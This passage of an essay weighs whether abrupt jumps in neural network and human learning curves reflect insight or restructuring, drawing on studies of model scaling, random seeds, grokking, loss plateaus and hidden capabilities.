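Psychologists have often treated sudden, delayed improvement as a sign that insight works differently from ordinary learning. Some computer models include a dedicated mechanism for insight. One has separate modules for explicit and implicit knowledge, and an insight occurs when an internal measure of confidence passes a threshold. Löwe and colleagues argue that no such mechanism is needed to explain the behaviour. Their network has one learning rule and no part that monitors its strategy, and it can change strategy without a rise in errors.

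One example is enough to show that sudden behaviour does not require a special mechanism. It does not show that people lack such a mechanism, because quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. If people learned nothing about colour until they suddenly noticed that it mattered, and had the same small chance of noticing on every trial, about one in 580, then about half would notice within 400 trials. Those who did would take 177 trials on average. This all-or-none process would also be sudden, selective and variable in its timing. Its average delay is almost the same as the networks' 175 trials, and both are longer than the 130 trials that people needed. The pattern of switches therefore cannot show whether people learned about colour gradually or noticed it all at once.

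Hidden weights also complicate the search for partial knowledge in people. Smith and Kounios interrupted people who were solving anagrams and found little or no partial knowledge. But a weight behind a closed gate does not affect a network's answers, so it would not improve an interrupted guess either. The underlying change could therefore be gradual even if behaviour shows no partial knowledge. The theory's drawback is that behaviour alone can't confirm this hidden change, though researchers can look for it inside networks, including much larger ones.

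Another objection is that the participants were never stuck. They had a strategy that worked, nobody had asked them to find a better one, and the shortcut did not exist until halfway through the task. The students who traced gears before they discovered the odd-even rule were not stuck either. Löwe and colleagues accept that their task differs from classic insight problems and describe it as a special case. They compare the delay before people find the shortcut to an impasse, because people keep missing a solution that is already available.

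They also point to the similar number reduction task, which psychologists have long used to study insight. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes how people respond faster in that task once they discover a hidden regularity. The dot task therefore belongs to an established family of experiments. But the objection still applies, because people in the number reduction task also have a method that works from the start, so they can miss the shortcut without ever being stuck on the problem.

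The network also receives much of the solution in advance. Colour is supplied as a separate number with a clear meaning, so the network only has to give that number more influence. A person facing the four-tree puzzle has to think of a hill, which the puzzle doesn't mention. Löwe and colleagues say in one place that their model lacks complex mechanisms such as restructuring, and in another that it shows fast restructuring can occur in simple networks. The first description is more convincing, since the network changes how much it relies on two fixed inputs and never forms a new one.

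The argument is only about behaviour. Löwe and colleagues say that present-day machines cannot have aha moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking. They suggest that when gradual learning produces a sudden change in people's performance, that change could give rise to the aha feeling. The experiment did not test this, because people answered questions about the colour rule but not about how it felt to discover it.

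### A nap as a test of the theory

If a penalty on gates affects when a network switches, something similar in the brain might affect when people do. One candidate is the weakening of connections between nerve cells that some researchers think happens during sleep. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, gave 90 people a version of the dot task with a 20-minute nap in the middle. The colour became informative 50 trials before the nap. The researchers excluded 15 people who found the rule before the nap and seven whose brain recordings were too poor, leaving 68.

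Of the 28 people who reached N2, a fairly light sleep stage, 24 (85.7%) found the colour rule afterwards. So did 14 of the 22 (63.6%) who reached only N1, the lightest stage, and 10 of the 18 (55.5%) who stayed awake. The difference between the N2 and awake groups was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the N1 group did not differ significantly from either.

Before collecting their data, Löwe and colleagues predicted that N1 sleep would help insight and N2 sleep would hinder it. They based this on *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues, 2021), which found that 83% of people discovered a hidden mathematical rule after N1 sleep, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached N2. Löwe and colleagues found no support for either prediction. They do not know why the results differ, but the two studies used different tasks. In the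 mathematical task, the instructions gave people the first rule, and the hidden rule was present from the start.

They then looked at how steeply electrical activity in the brain declines from slow frequencies to fast ones. The decline becomes steeper in deeper sleep, and some researchers have linked it indirectly to the weakening of connections. The decline was also steeper in people who later found the rule. But once the researchers accounted for sleep stage, steepness improved the prediction only marginally (p = 0.06). The analysis was exploratory, and they note that it is unclear whether connections weaken at all in this kind of sleep.

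Even if they do, the link to the network model is doubtful. Stronger regularisation made the networks switch less often and later, whereas deeper sleep was associated with more discoveries. Löwe and colleagues suggest that the nap weakened what people had already learned and gave them a "clean slate" for discovering the rule. That is plausible, but it differs from a constant penalty that keeps a gate closed during learning. They could test the clean-slate idea in the same networks by shrinking all the weights and gates once, shortly after colour becomes informative, and checking whether more networks then switch.

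The researchers also did not randomly assign people to sleep or stay awake, so those who fell asleep more deeply may have differed in other ways that helped them find the rule. The researchers report that 70.6% of people found it after the break, compared with 49.5% in the 2024 experiment, which had no break. This comparison cannot establish how much the nap helped, because the two studies used different standards. The nap study counted anyone with more than 85% accuracy on the hardest trials in the final block before the instructions revealed the rule, while the earlier study required an unusually steep rise.

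## Whether the curve describes any single learner

GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is between two models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. OpenAI trained them separately, so the jump doesn't show a single network improving. To find a counterpart of insight, researchers need a curve that follows one network over time.

### Children of different ages

Developmental psychologists have the same problem. In a cross-sectional study they test children of different ages once, and in a longitudinal study they test the same children repeatedly. Suppose 10% of five-year-olds, 50% of six-year-olds and 90% of seven-year-olds know that pouring water into a taller glass does not make more of it. Every child may have switched beliefs overnight, some at five and some at six, or each child may have wavered for two years, giving the right answer more and more often. The average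 rises steadily in both cases, so psychologists can only find out which happened by testing the same children repeatedly.

A curve across model sizes is cross-sectional. In one respect it is worse than the study of children, because every seven-year-old was once five, but the model with 175 billion parameters was never a model with 13 billion.

The large model also started with random weights, though, and learned addition at some point in training, perhaps abruptly. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss perform about equally well. As a large model trains, its loss passes through the values at which smaller models finished, so the smaller models may show roughly what the large one could do at earlier stages. A curve across sizes would then approximate how one network's abilities developed during training. This approximation requires models with equal loss to have equal abilities,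 but repeated training runs have sometimes produced models with the same loss and different abilities.

Engineers can also enlarge a network while it is learning. One way is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, which gives the network more weights to train without changing its behavior. If the network then acquired an ability abruptly, a single learner would have changed, and its larger size might partly explain the change. But the GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM models behind the 2022 curves were not enlarged this way.

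### Two hundred runs at each size

Most curves across model sizes are based on one network per size, so it is unclear how much of the curve is due to luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The answers were written in reverse order, and extra symbols marked matching digits. The researchers varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12, and trained networks from 200 random seeds at each size. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size.

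At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that coped with the longer sums and one of networks that mostly failed. An invented example shows what this does to a curve. Suppose that failures always score 5% and successes always score 90%, and that larger networks succeed more often:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
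| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at every step, but no network scores near 39% or 56%. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, and where it falls is random. The researcher also has a 39% chance of seeing the score drop at least once as the networks get larger.

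Zhao and colleagues calculated BIG-bench's breakthroughness and linearity metrics separately for each seed and found both sharp and smooth curves. On the counting task, seed 93 produced a sudden jump and seed 205 an almost straight climb, with the same training data and settings. Researchers often keep the seed fixed when they compare sizes, but this does not make the networks versions of one another. Zhao and colleagues point out that the initial weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

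On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain network size. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both changed more gradually. On the counting task, wider networks sometimes did worse on average, but only because fewer of them succeeded. The average score of the successful runs kept rising.

Exact-match marking could have created the two clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous measure. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these values over all answers. The clusters remained, so exact-match marking does not explain them.

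These results support one part of the threshold view. At the smallest sizes no network could add the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret that size as the minimum capacity for the task. But networks had to be larger before most runs succeeded, so a curve with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high. If one run in 20 succeeds at a given size, a researcher needs 14 runs to have an even chance of seeing a success. Some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed may be too high for the same reason.

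Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, so the clusters do not show how any single network reached its final state. Abrupt learning alone could produce two clusters if networks jump at different times and training stops at a fixed point, because some networks will have jumped and others will not. Something similar happened in the dot task, where about half of the networks had not switched by the end of training. The failures on addition probably have a different explanation, since those networks had already mastered sums of the lengths they trained on, and further training would have done little to change their method.

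### Clusters in language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made 80 copies, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU.

When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. At 10%, scores fell into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, all the copies scored about 25% or more. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that score consistently with the 10% mixture.

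Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the copies that scored near zero were not giving valid answers. The split in accuracy is therefore mainly between models that had learned the multiple-choice format and models that had not. Learning the format is a modest achievement, and calling it a breakthrough overstates it. The comparison of model sizes is also weak, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. All the copies also kept most of their original weights, so the experiment concerns relearning more than first learning.

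Still, the loss on MMLU also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster for the 10% mixture (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth cluster, so copies that predicted text about equally well could differ sharply on MMLU. This is a problem for treating small models as earlier stages of a large one.

Larger networks can also differ more from one another than small ones do. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "does". A rule that moves the first auxiliary verb would produce a question beginning with "doesn't". Every question in the training data fit both rules. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed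 neither consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer networks had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would also have been 70%, and a graph of averages would have shown no difference between the two sizes.

### How far ordinary training runs agree

Repeated runs of ordinary language models look much more alike. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added runs to the Pythia family so that each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, had ten runs with different random seeds. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had spiked during training.

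Similar accuracy does not mean the same answers, however. The researchers compared runs question by question with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers.

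Models of every size also began to improve on the tests around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, close to when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. This supports the reply that a large model goes through transitions of its own. But a transition that small and large models go through at the same time cannot explain why only the large ones end up with some further ability.

The researchers also used statistics of the weights to divide each run into five states, and for most sizes the runs changed state at about the same steps. This is evidence that the runs share a schedule, but not that they change suddenly, because a method that must divide training into a few states will put boundaries even in a smooth process.

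The findings of *PolyPythias* and Zhao and colleagues are compatible. On the harder tests, where a jump might have appeared, all the Pythia models were guessing, so no run succeeded where others failed. Ten seeds are also too few to find rare successes reliably. If one run in 20 acquired an ability, a set of ten runs would miss it 60% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found their clearest clusters on tests that went beyond the training data, such as longer sums, where more than one solution fits the training data.

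### Sudden learners in a smooth average

Averaging can also hide jumps. According to the review *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that researchers study the individual animal. Psychologists then disagreed about whether animals learn by trial and error or by testing hypotheses, and a group average can make hypothesis testing look like trial and error. In 1956, William Estes warned that a given average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves.

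Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulate 50 learners who sort items into two categories. Each learner guesses until a certain moment and is nearly perfect afterwards. That moment varies widely between learners, so their average accuracy climbs gradually from 50% towards 100%, even though no single learner improves gradually.

Their remedy is the backward learning curve. For each learner, the researcher finds the first block of trials in which the learner reaches a set standard, here 83% correct, and then maintains it. The researcher labels that block 0 and averages the learners' scores in the blocks before and after it. In the simulation, the jump is visible again in this realigned average.

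The sudden jump also appeared in real people. In one experiment, people sorted striped patterns that differed in stripe width and angle, and a simple rule gave the right answer. Their accuracy averaged 56% before block 0 and 97% from then on, and most of the change came between one block of six trials and the next. A second experiment with rectangles gave almost the same result.

Backward curves can exaggerate a jump, because by definition the learner fell short of the standard just before block 0. Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of earlier and later ability to measure this effect, and found that nearly all of the 41-point jump was real. They also tested two well-known models of category learning that adjust slightly after every trial. Neither model reproduced the jump, so they concluded that people do not learn such rules by gradual adjustment. That conclusion goes too far, because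 Löwe and colleagues' networks also learn in small steps and still switch abruptly. The problem may therefore lie in the design of the two models.

In animals the evidence is mixed. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) looked at individual learning curves from several species and concluded that the familiar gradual curve is largely a product of averaging, because most animals went abruptly from the untrained level to the trained one. Bees provide an especially clear case. In experiments that *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* analyses, most bees began to respond early and kept responding, while others never responded at all. The level at which the group's curve flattened out was close to

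share of bees that responded at all × how consistently those bees responded

If 60% of the bees learn and each responds on 90% of later trials, the group's average curve levels off at 54%. Someone who saw only the curve might conclude that a typical bee had half learned the task. Zhao and colleagues' averages mix successes and failures in the same way.

Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, found a different pattern in rats learning to approach a food dispenser. Individual rats often started responding late, but their responses then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows from the first trial but affects behaviour only after it passes a threshold fitted the data as well as a curve with a built-in delay. A rat that starts responding late may therefore have been learning from the first trial.

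Individual curves are noisy, too. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes practice on four tasks where the group averages were smooth but the individual curves looked considerably different. According to the article, however, a smooth curve often explains apparent steps just as well, and researchers need a very large number of observations to tell the two apart. Estes and Maddox (2005) likewise treat the choice between individual and average data as a trade-off between risks in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*.

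Averaging may also affect the blackboard study of mathematicians. The gradual climb in surprisal appeared in an average over 24 insights. If surprisal rose suddenly each time, but at various moments before the insight, the average would still climb gradually. The smooth rise is therefore weak evidence that any one mathematician's state of mind was slowly losing stability.

### Jumps too small to see

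A single network's loss is an average as well. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that it hides a great many small jumps. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a simple skill. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The theory's last assumption is that the share of predictions that need the k-th quantum falls off as

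k^(−(α + 1))

where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, a network that has learned the first n of them has a loss of roughly

floor + constant × n^(−α)

which has the same form as the scaling laws. With α at 0.4, doubling the number of quanta removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. Each individual jump soon becomes invisible. After the first hundred quanta, the next one affects only about one prediction in 2,000.

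Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of the odd-or-even task that Nam and colleagues later used, with some versions much more common than others. The loss on each version stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly. They built the data to satisfy their assumptions, so the experiment shows only that smooth scaling can consist of jumps.

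The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. They call a token monogenic if its loss dropped at one particular size and polygenic if it improved at several, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many. Most tokens were polygenic, and Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting these requires several quanta. That assumption makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to any smooth decline. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so they could not rule out that the sharp drops were noise, a concern that Zhao and colleagues' results strengthen.

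Even if knowledge comes in separate skills, a network may not learn them one at a time. In the formula that Nam and colleagues use, a rarer skill takes proportionately longer both to start improving and to finish. Suppose every skill starts at 0.0001 of its final strength and α is again 0.4. By the time a network has brought 100 skills to 90% of their final strength, about 40 more are between 10% and 90%. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that networks probably learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which complicates the link between quanta and emergent abilities.

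### Breaks beneath a smooth loss

Michaud and colleagues inferred hidden jumps mostly by comparing models of different sizes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them in the training of a single network. Recording the loss on each token separately and grouping tokens with similarly shaped curves can miss these jumps, because a token may depend on several skills whose effects blend into one smooth curve.

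Their method, POLCA, therefore also divides up the network's movement. A network with 9 million weights can change in 9 million independent directions. POLCA selects a few dozen, roughly those in which the slope of the loss changes fastest, and estimates how much of each token's improvement came from movement in each direction:

change in loss ≈ (slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance the weights moved in that direction)

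plus a correction for curvature. Adding these changes up over training gives a separate curve for every token in every direction, and a clustering program then groups tokens with similar curves.

The researchers first tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to know whether the method could detect carrying, the skill of adding the 1 left over from the previous column, if they didn't specify that skill in advance. They counted a break as hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

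| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden break |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time, so a cluster with 51% carries has hardly isolated the skill. POLCA has an advantage in this comparison because it forms new clusters for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce a nearly pure one. But those extra chances don't fully explain its success, since one of the top two directions already produced a cluster with 90% carries.

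The researchers then trained a network of 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One such cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, improvement on one kind of noun phrase came with a smaller setback on a second kind.

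These results make it plausible that smooth learning contains abrupt parts, but the breaks are not hidden jumps in ability. The loss on the carry tokens fell fairly smoothly. Only the part of it that Kangaslahti and colleagues attribute to one direction changed sharply, and the network was moving in all directions at once. They date a break by where a curve bends most, as Chen and colleagues did for BERT. The 36% in the table is therefore the share of clusters that bent late, and does not measure how sharply they bent. So far, the evidence comes from small networks whose progress the researchers could measure every 20 steps.

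### Curves that can bear on insight

A curve across model sizes with one run per size cannot show an insight, because it doesn't follow any network as it learns and some of its shape is due to chance. With many runs per size, it shows how size affects the odds that a network will acquire an ability, which is useful mainly for choosing what to study next. At a size where some runs succeed and others fail, researchers can compare networks with the same design and the same kind of training data, and look for where their training diverged.

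The average loss of one network tracks a single learner, but it is usually too coarse to show a jump in one skill. A change as widespread as the formation of induction heads can leave a visible bump in the loss, but a jump in a skill that affects one prediction in 2,000 cannot. A smooth loss is therefore no evidence that a network learned everything gradually.

A curve best describes a single learner when it tracks one network on one narrow task during training, using a continuous score measured at closely spaced checkpoints. Researchers also need several runs to know whether a jump recurs. Averaging those runs step by step may smooth the jump away, so researchers should align them at the moment each one improved. They should then check, as Smith and Ell did, how much of the jump comes from the alignment. The same standard applies to people. Löwe and colleagues met much of it in the dot task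 by fitting a separate curve to each person and each network, which is one reason their comparison is more informative than any graph of accuracy against model size.

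## Whether a jump in behaviour shows that something was restructured

A closely measured curve for one network can establish that its behaviour jumped. Calling the jump an insight usually involves a further claim, that the network found a new way of representing the task. The curve alone can't support that claim, because behaviour and internal organisation can each change abruptly or gradually, in any combination:

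| Behaviour | Internal change | Best case so far | Weakness of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Abrupt | Induction heads form as accuracy jumps | Single parts of the circuit can develop smoothly |
| Abrupt | Gradual | Attention improves on a plateau, before the loss drops | Researchers tracked only some parts of the network |
| Gradual | Abrupt | Breaks beneath a smooth loss | Researchers divided up the loss or the predictions and did not find a mechanism |
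| Gradual | Gradual | A network with a single weight | The network is too simple to restructure anything |

In the last case the weight is the whole mechanism, so behaviour and mechanism can only change together. For language models, researchers have documented only the behavioural half of this combination. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness across checkpoints and found that accuracy grew fairly smoothly, despite large fluctuations. It tracked accuracy and loss, so the internal changes could have been of either kind.

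The BERT model that Chen and colleagues prevented from forming its specialised grammatical heads provides some evidence of abrupt change beneath gradual behaviour. After the model adopted its alternative strategy, its loss fell smoothly, but its ability to predict words from runs of neighbouring words improved in a series of jumps, first for the longest runs and then for shorter ones. In the normal model, the jumps for all lengths seemed to happen at the same time, although widely spaced checkpoints may have hidden their order. Like the hidden breaks that Kangaslahti and colleagues found, these are sudden improvements in some of a model's predictions, and nobody has traced them to a new mechanism.

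### How behaviour and mechanism come apart

Suppose that a network's old method gives a wrong answer a score of 5, while a new method gives the right answer a score s that rises steadily from 0 to 10 during training. If the network chooses between the two answers in the usual way,

chance of the right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − s))

The probability of a correct answer is 12% when the new method's score, s, is 3 and 88% when s is 7. The new method grows at a constant rate, but most of the improvement in behaviour comes in the middle two-fifths of that growth. If the network always gives the answer with the higher score, its accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% when s passes 5.

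A network can also be restructured without a jump in behaviour, if the old and new methods give the same answers. In the experiment on turning statements into questions, both rules for choosing which auxiliary verb to move fitted every question in the training data. A network could switch abruptly from one rule to the other without changing any of its answers on sentences like those in the training data.

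### Gradual change during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied abrupt learning in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The network read 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and had to produce 16 more. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. If the input begins 5, 14, 9, the output should begin 5, 2, 6. Every training step used new sequences, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. Its loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped steeply.

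Each output depends on only one or two inputs, so Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the network's attention went to the right ones:

attention progress = attention to the relevant inputs / total attention

The measure of attention progress ignores minus signs, because attention can be negative in this design. Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved.

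On the plateau, the network soon got the first output right, since that only required copying. After that it tended to repeat itself. By about step 50, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one. The lists of numbers that represented different output positions had also become nearly parallel, which Gopalani and Hu call representation collapse. Their average similarity reached about 0.95, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Repetition and collapse both arose during the first steps of training and began to fade while the loss was still flat.

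The collapse seems to owe more to the early training of transformers than to a mistaken view of this task, although a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer looks a little like a person at an impasse. Transformers learn repetition easily, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the right answer was to repeat the first number 16 times. Four Pythia models also collapsed within a few steps of the start of training, with similarities rising from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These results show that the collapse also happens in larger models, but not that any particular ability jumped when it ended.

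Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention caused the plateau by altering attention during training. When they multiplied attention to the relevant inputs by ten from the start, similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and the network learned sooner. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the collapse and the plateau. They also started some networks with already trained attention weights and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the inputs), and these networks learned the rest without a significant plateau. Trained embeddings alone did not help, and neither did a trained MLP.

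This is good evidence that slow progress in attention delayed the jump, but it does not show that the whole network changed gradually. The later layers, which work out the sums, could have changed abruptly once attention supplied the right inputs.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a small transformer that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. The network soon memorised its training examples but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could solve new ones. Once trained, it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, using five frequencies of rotation. The researchers measured the loss of earlier checkpoints with only these frequencies left in the output (restricted loss) and with only these removed (excluded loss). After about 1,400 passes, restricted loss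 began to fall and excluded loss began to rise, long before performance on new examples improved. A third measure, of how far the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, rose sharply only around the time of the jump, so whether the internal change looks gradual depends partly on what researchers measure.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A network can also have an ability that standard tests miss. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs drew these almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed.

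The researchers then tried specifying a stronger blue than usual in the prompt, or instead adding the network's internal component for "blue" to its representation of the prompt. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps, whatever the random seed. For runs that eventually succeeded with ordinary prompts, the researchers also took the part of the finished network that processes prompts and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. These hybrids began to succeed at about the same point as the other two methods. The last part of training therefore seems mainly to have connected ordinary prompts to an ability the network already had.

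In an experiment with photographs of faces, the training images included no women with hats. Ordinary prompts failed to produce such images during 2 million steps of training, but interventions inside the model began to produce them after about 500,000 steps. An observer who relied on ordinary prompts would have seen no jump.

These are stronger examples of hidden ability than the "silent knowledge" in the dot task, because the right intervention makes the network produce the whole image. The same interventions failed at earlier checkpoints, which suggests that they don't supply the ability themselves.

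Park and colleagues believe that the hidden ability appears suddenly, unlike the mechanism in grokking, which forms gradually. Their evidence that the ability appears suddenly is less direct than their evidence that it was hidden. They measured how often classifiers recognised the images as small and blue, so a steadily improving representation could have crossed the classifiers' boundary all at once.

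The networks' mistakes are more informative. When asked for a small blue circle, a network at first produced images more and more like one of the kinds it had seen in training. At about the point where the interventions began to work, its images started to change towards a small blue circle, though they were still wrong. This change in direction did not show up in the loss or the accuracy.

### Comparing the insides of two models

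Internal evidence is harder to interpret when it comes from models of different sizes. Samuel Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, argues that scale restructures reasoning. He compared two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using more than 25,000 step-by-step answers in four domains. One of his measures counts how many directions are needed to capture 95% of the variation in a model's internal states:

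| Domain | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Programming | 115 | 92 |

Anderson calls the change in law "crystallization" and compares it to a phase transition. In law, the paths from the start of an answer to its end also became more alike, with average alignment rising from 0.72 to 0.94.

The counts in the table are weaker evidence about reasoning than his interpretation suggests, because they come from the model's state at the last token of the question, before it has written any of its answer. The analysis also seems to have stopped counting at about 500, since the number 501 appears in three of the eight conditions. If so, the number of directions in law still fell, but the number in mathematics could have changed a good deal without affecting the reported count.

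Another measure divides each count by the typical number of directions within a single answer. In law, this ratio fell from 9.82 to 0.98, which Anderson interprets as a complicated structure being untangled. But his figures imply that the divisor rose from about 51 to about 280. Most of the fall therefore came from single answers varying in more directions, which is hard to describe as simplification. The value of 51 appears in four conditions, so it may be another ceiling.

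The two models also belong to different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. Anderson acknowledges that two sizes are too few to distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression, and that his results are correlational. At most, the comparison shows that two finished models represent the same legal questions differently. It would take several models of each size, trained on the same data, to show that size caused the difference, and checkpoints from a single run to show that a network was reorganised during training. The study also describes the models' geometry without comparing their accuracy, so it does not show a jump in legal ability.

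### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a steep curve is not enough to call an ability emergent. They call an ability emergent only if a simpler description of the network's internal workings can still predict its behaviour, whether or not the ability appeared abruptly.

A jump can also occur without emergence. For example, a program may fail until its last component, such as a final control loop, is in place, and then its performance jumps only because the program is complete. The same reasoning applies to the view that jumps come from combined skills. If a network gains the last skill it needs for a task, the new ability is real, but the jump is no reason to think that the network now represents the task in a simpler way.

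Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious about systems that learn, such as language models. A language model could learn a separate mechanism for each regularity in its training text without ever forming a simpler internal model. Good performance looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the network's internals.

A transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves formed an internal representation of the board, which may be an example of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues are not convinced, because another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the network relied on it was weak. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In some networks, the error on new examples falls, rises and falls again as model size increases. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of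 the weights changed qualitatively at the peak between the two falls.

The network that learned to add by rotation meets the requirement well. A formula made of five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in its outputs, and replacing those outputs with the formula's values lowers the loss on new examples. No similarly short formula describes a memorised table of answers. The network would therefore count as emergent even though much of its new method formed gradually.

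Krakauer and colleagues also reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for systems that solve many problems with a few ideas, often by analogy. In a direct reply, *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) objects that most human expertise would fail this test. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and in one study, more expert bridge players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary new rules. Kilov argues that experts usually seem flexible because they have met so many variations before.

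This is a serious objection to the proposed standard for intelligence. The objection does not affect the requirement for a simpler internal description, because a skill that fails outside a narrow domain may still depend on a compact mechanism. Havlík defines emergence more loosely, and counts the ability to recognise cats as emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and not to a single neuron or layer. Most learned abilities would meet this definition, so it cannot identify the ones that involved restructuring.

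### What would establish restructuring

Restructuring is a change, so researchers need evidence of how the network worked before and after it. Even a compact description of a finished network does not show that the network once worked differently.

Researchers also need to show that the network uses the new mechanism, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers catalogued a wide range of information in networks' internal states between 2016 and 2019, and they urge caution in interpreting its presence. Removing or supplying a mechanism is a better test. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Gopalani and Hu instead supplied the finished attention pattern, which removed the plateau. The induction-head experiments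 used both methods.

If a network has switched to a new method, its mistakes should change as well. Practice with the same method mostly makes existing mistakes rarer, whereas a new method tends to introduce new ones and to solve problems that the old method could not. The most useful test problems are those on which the two methods give different answers, especially if researchers record their predictions before testing. The turn that Park and colleagues observed is suggestive because the networks began to make a different kind of mistake before they succeeded. Mistakes are weaker evidence than interventions, though, since two different mechanisms can fail in the same way.

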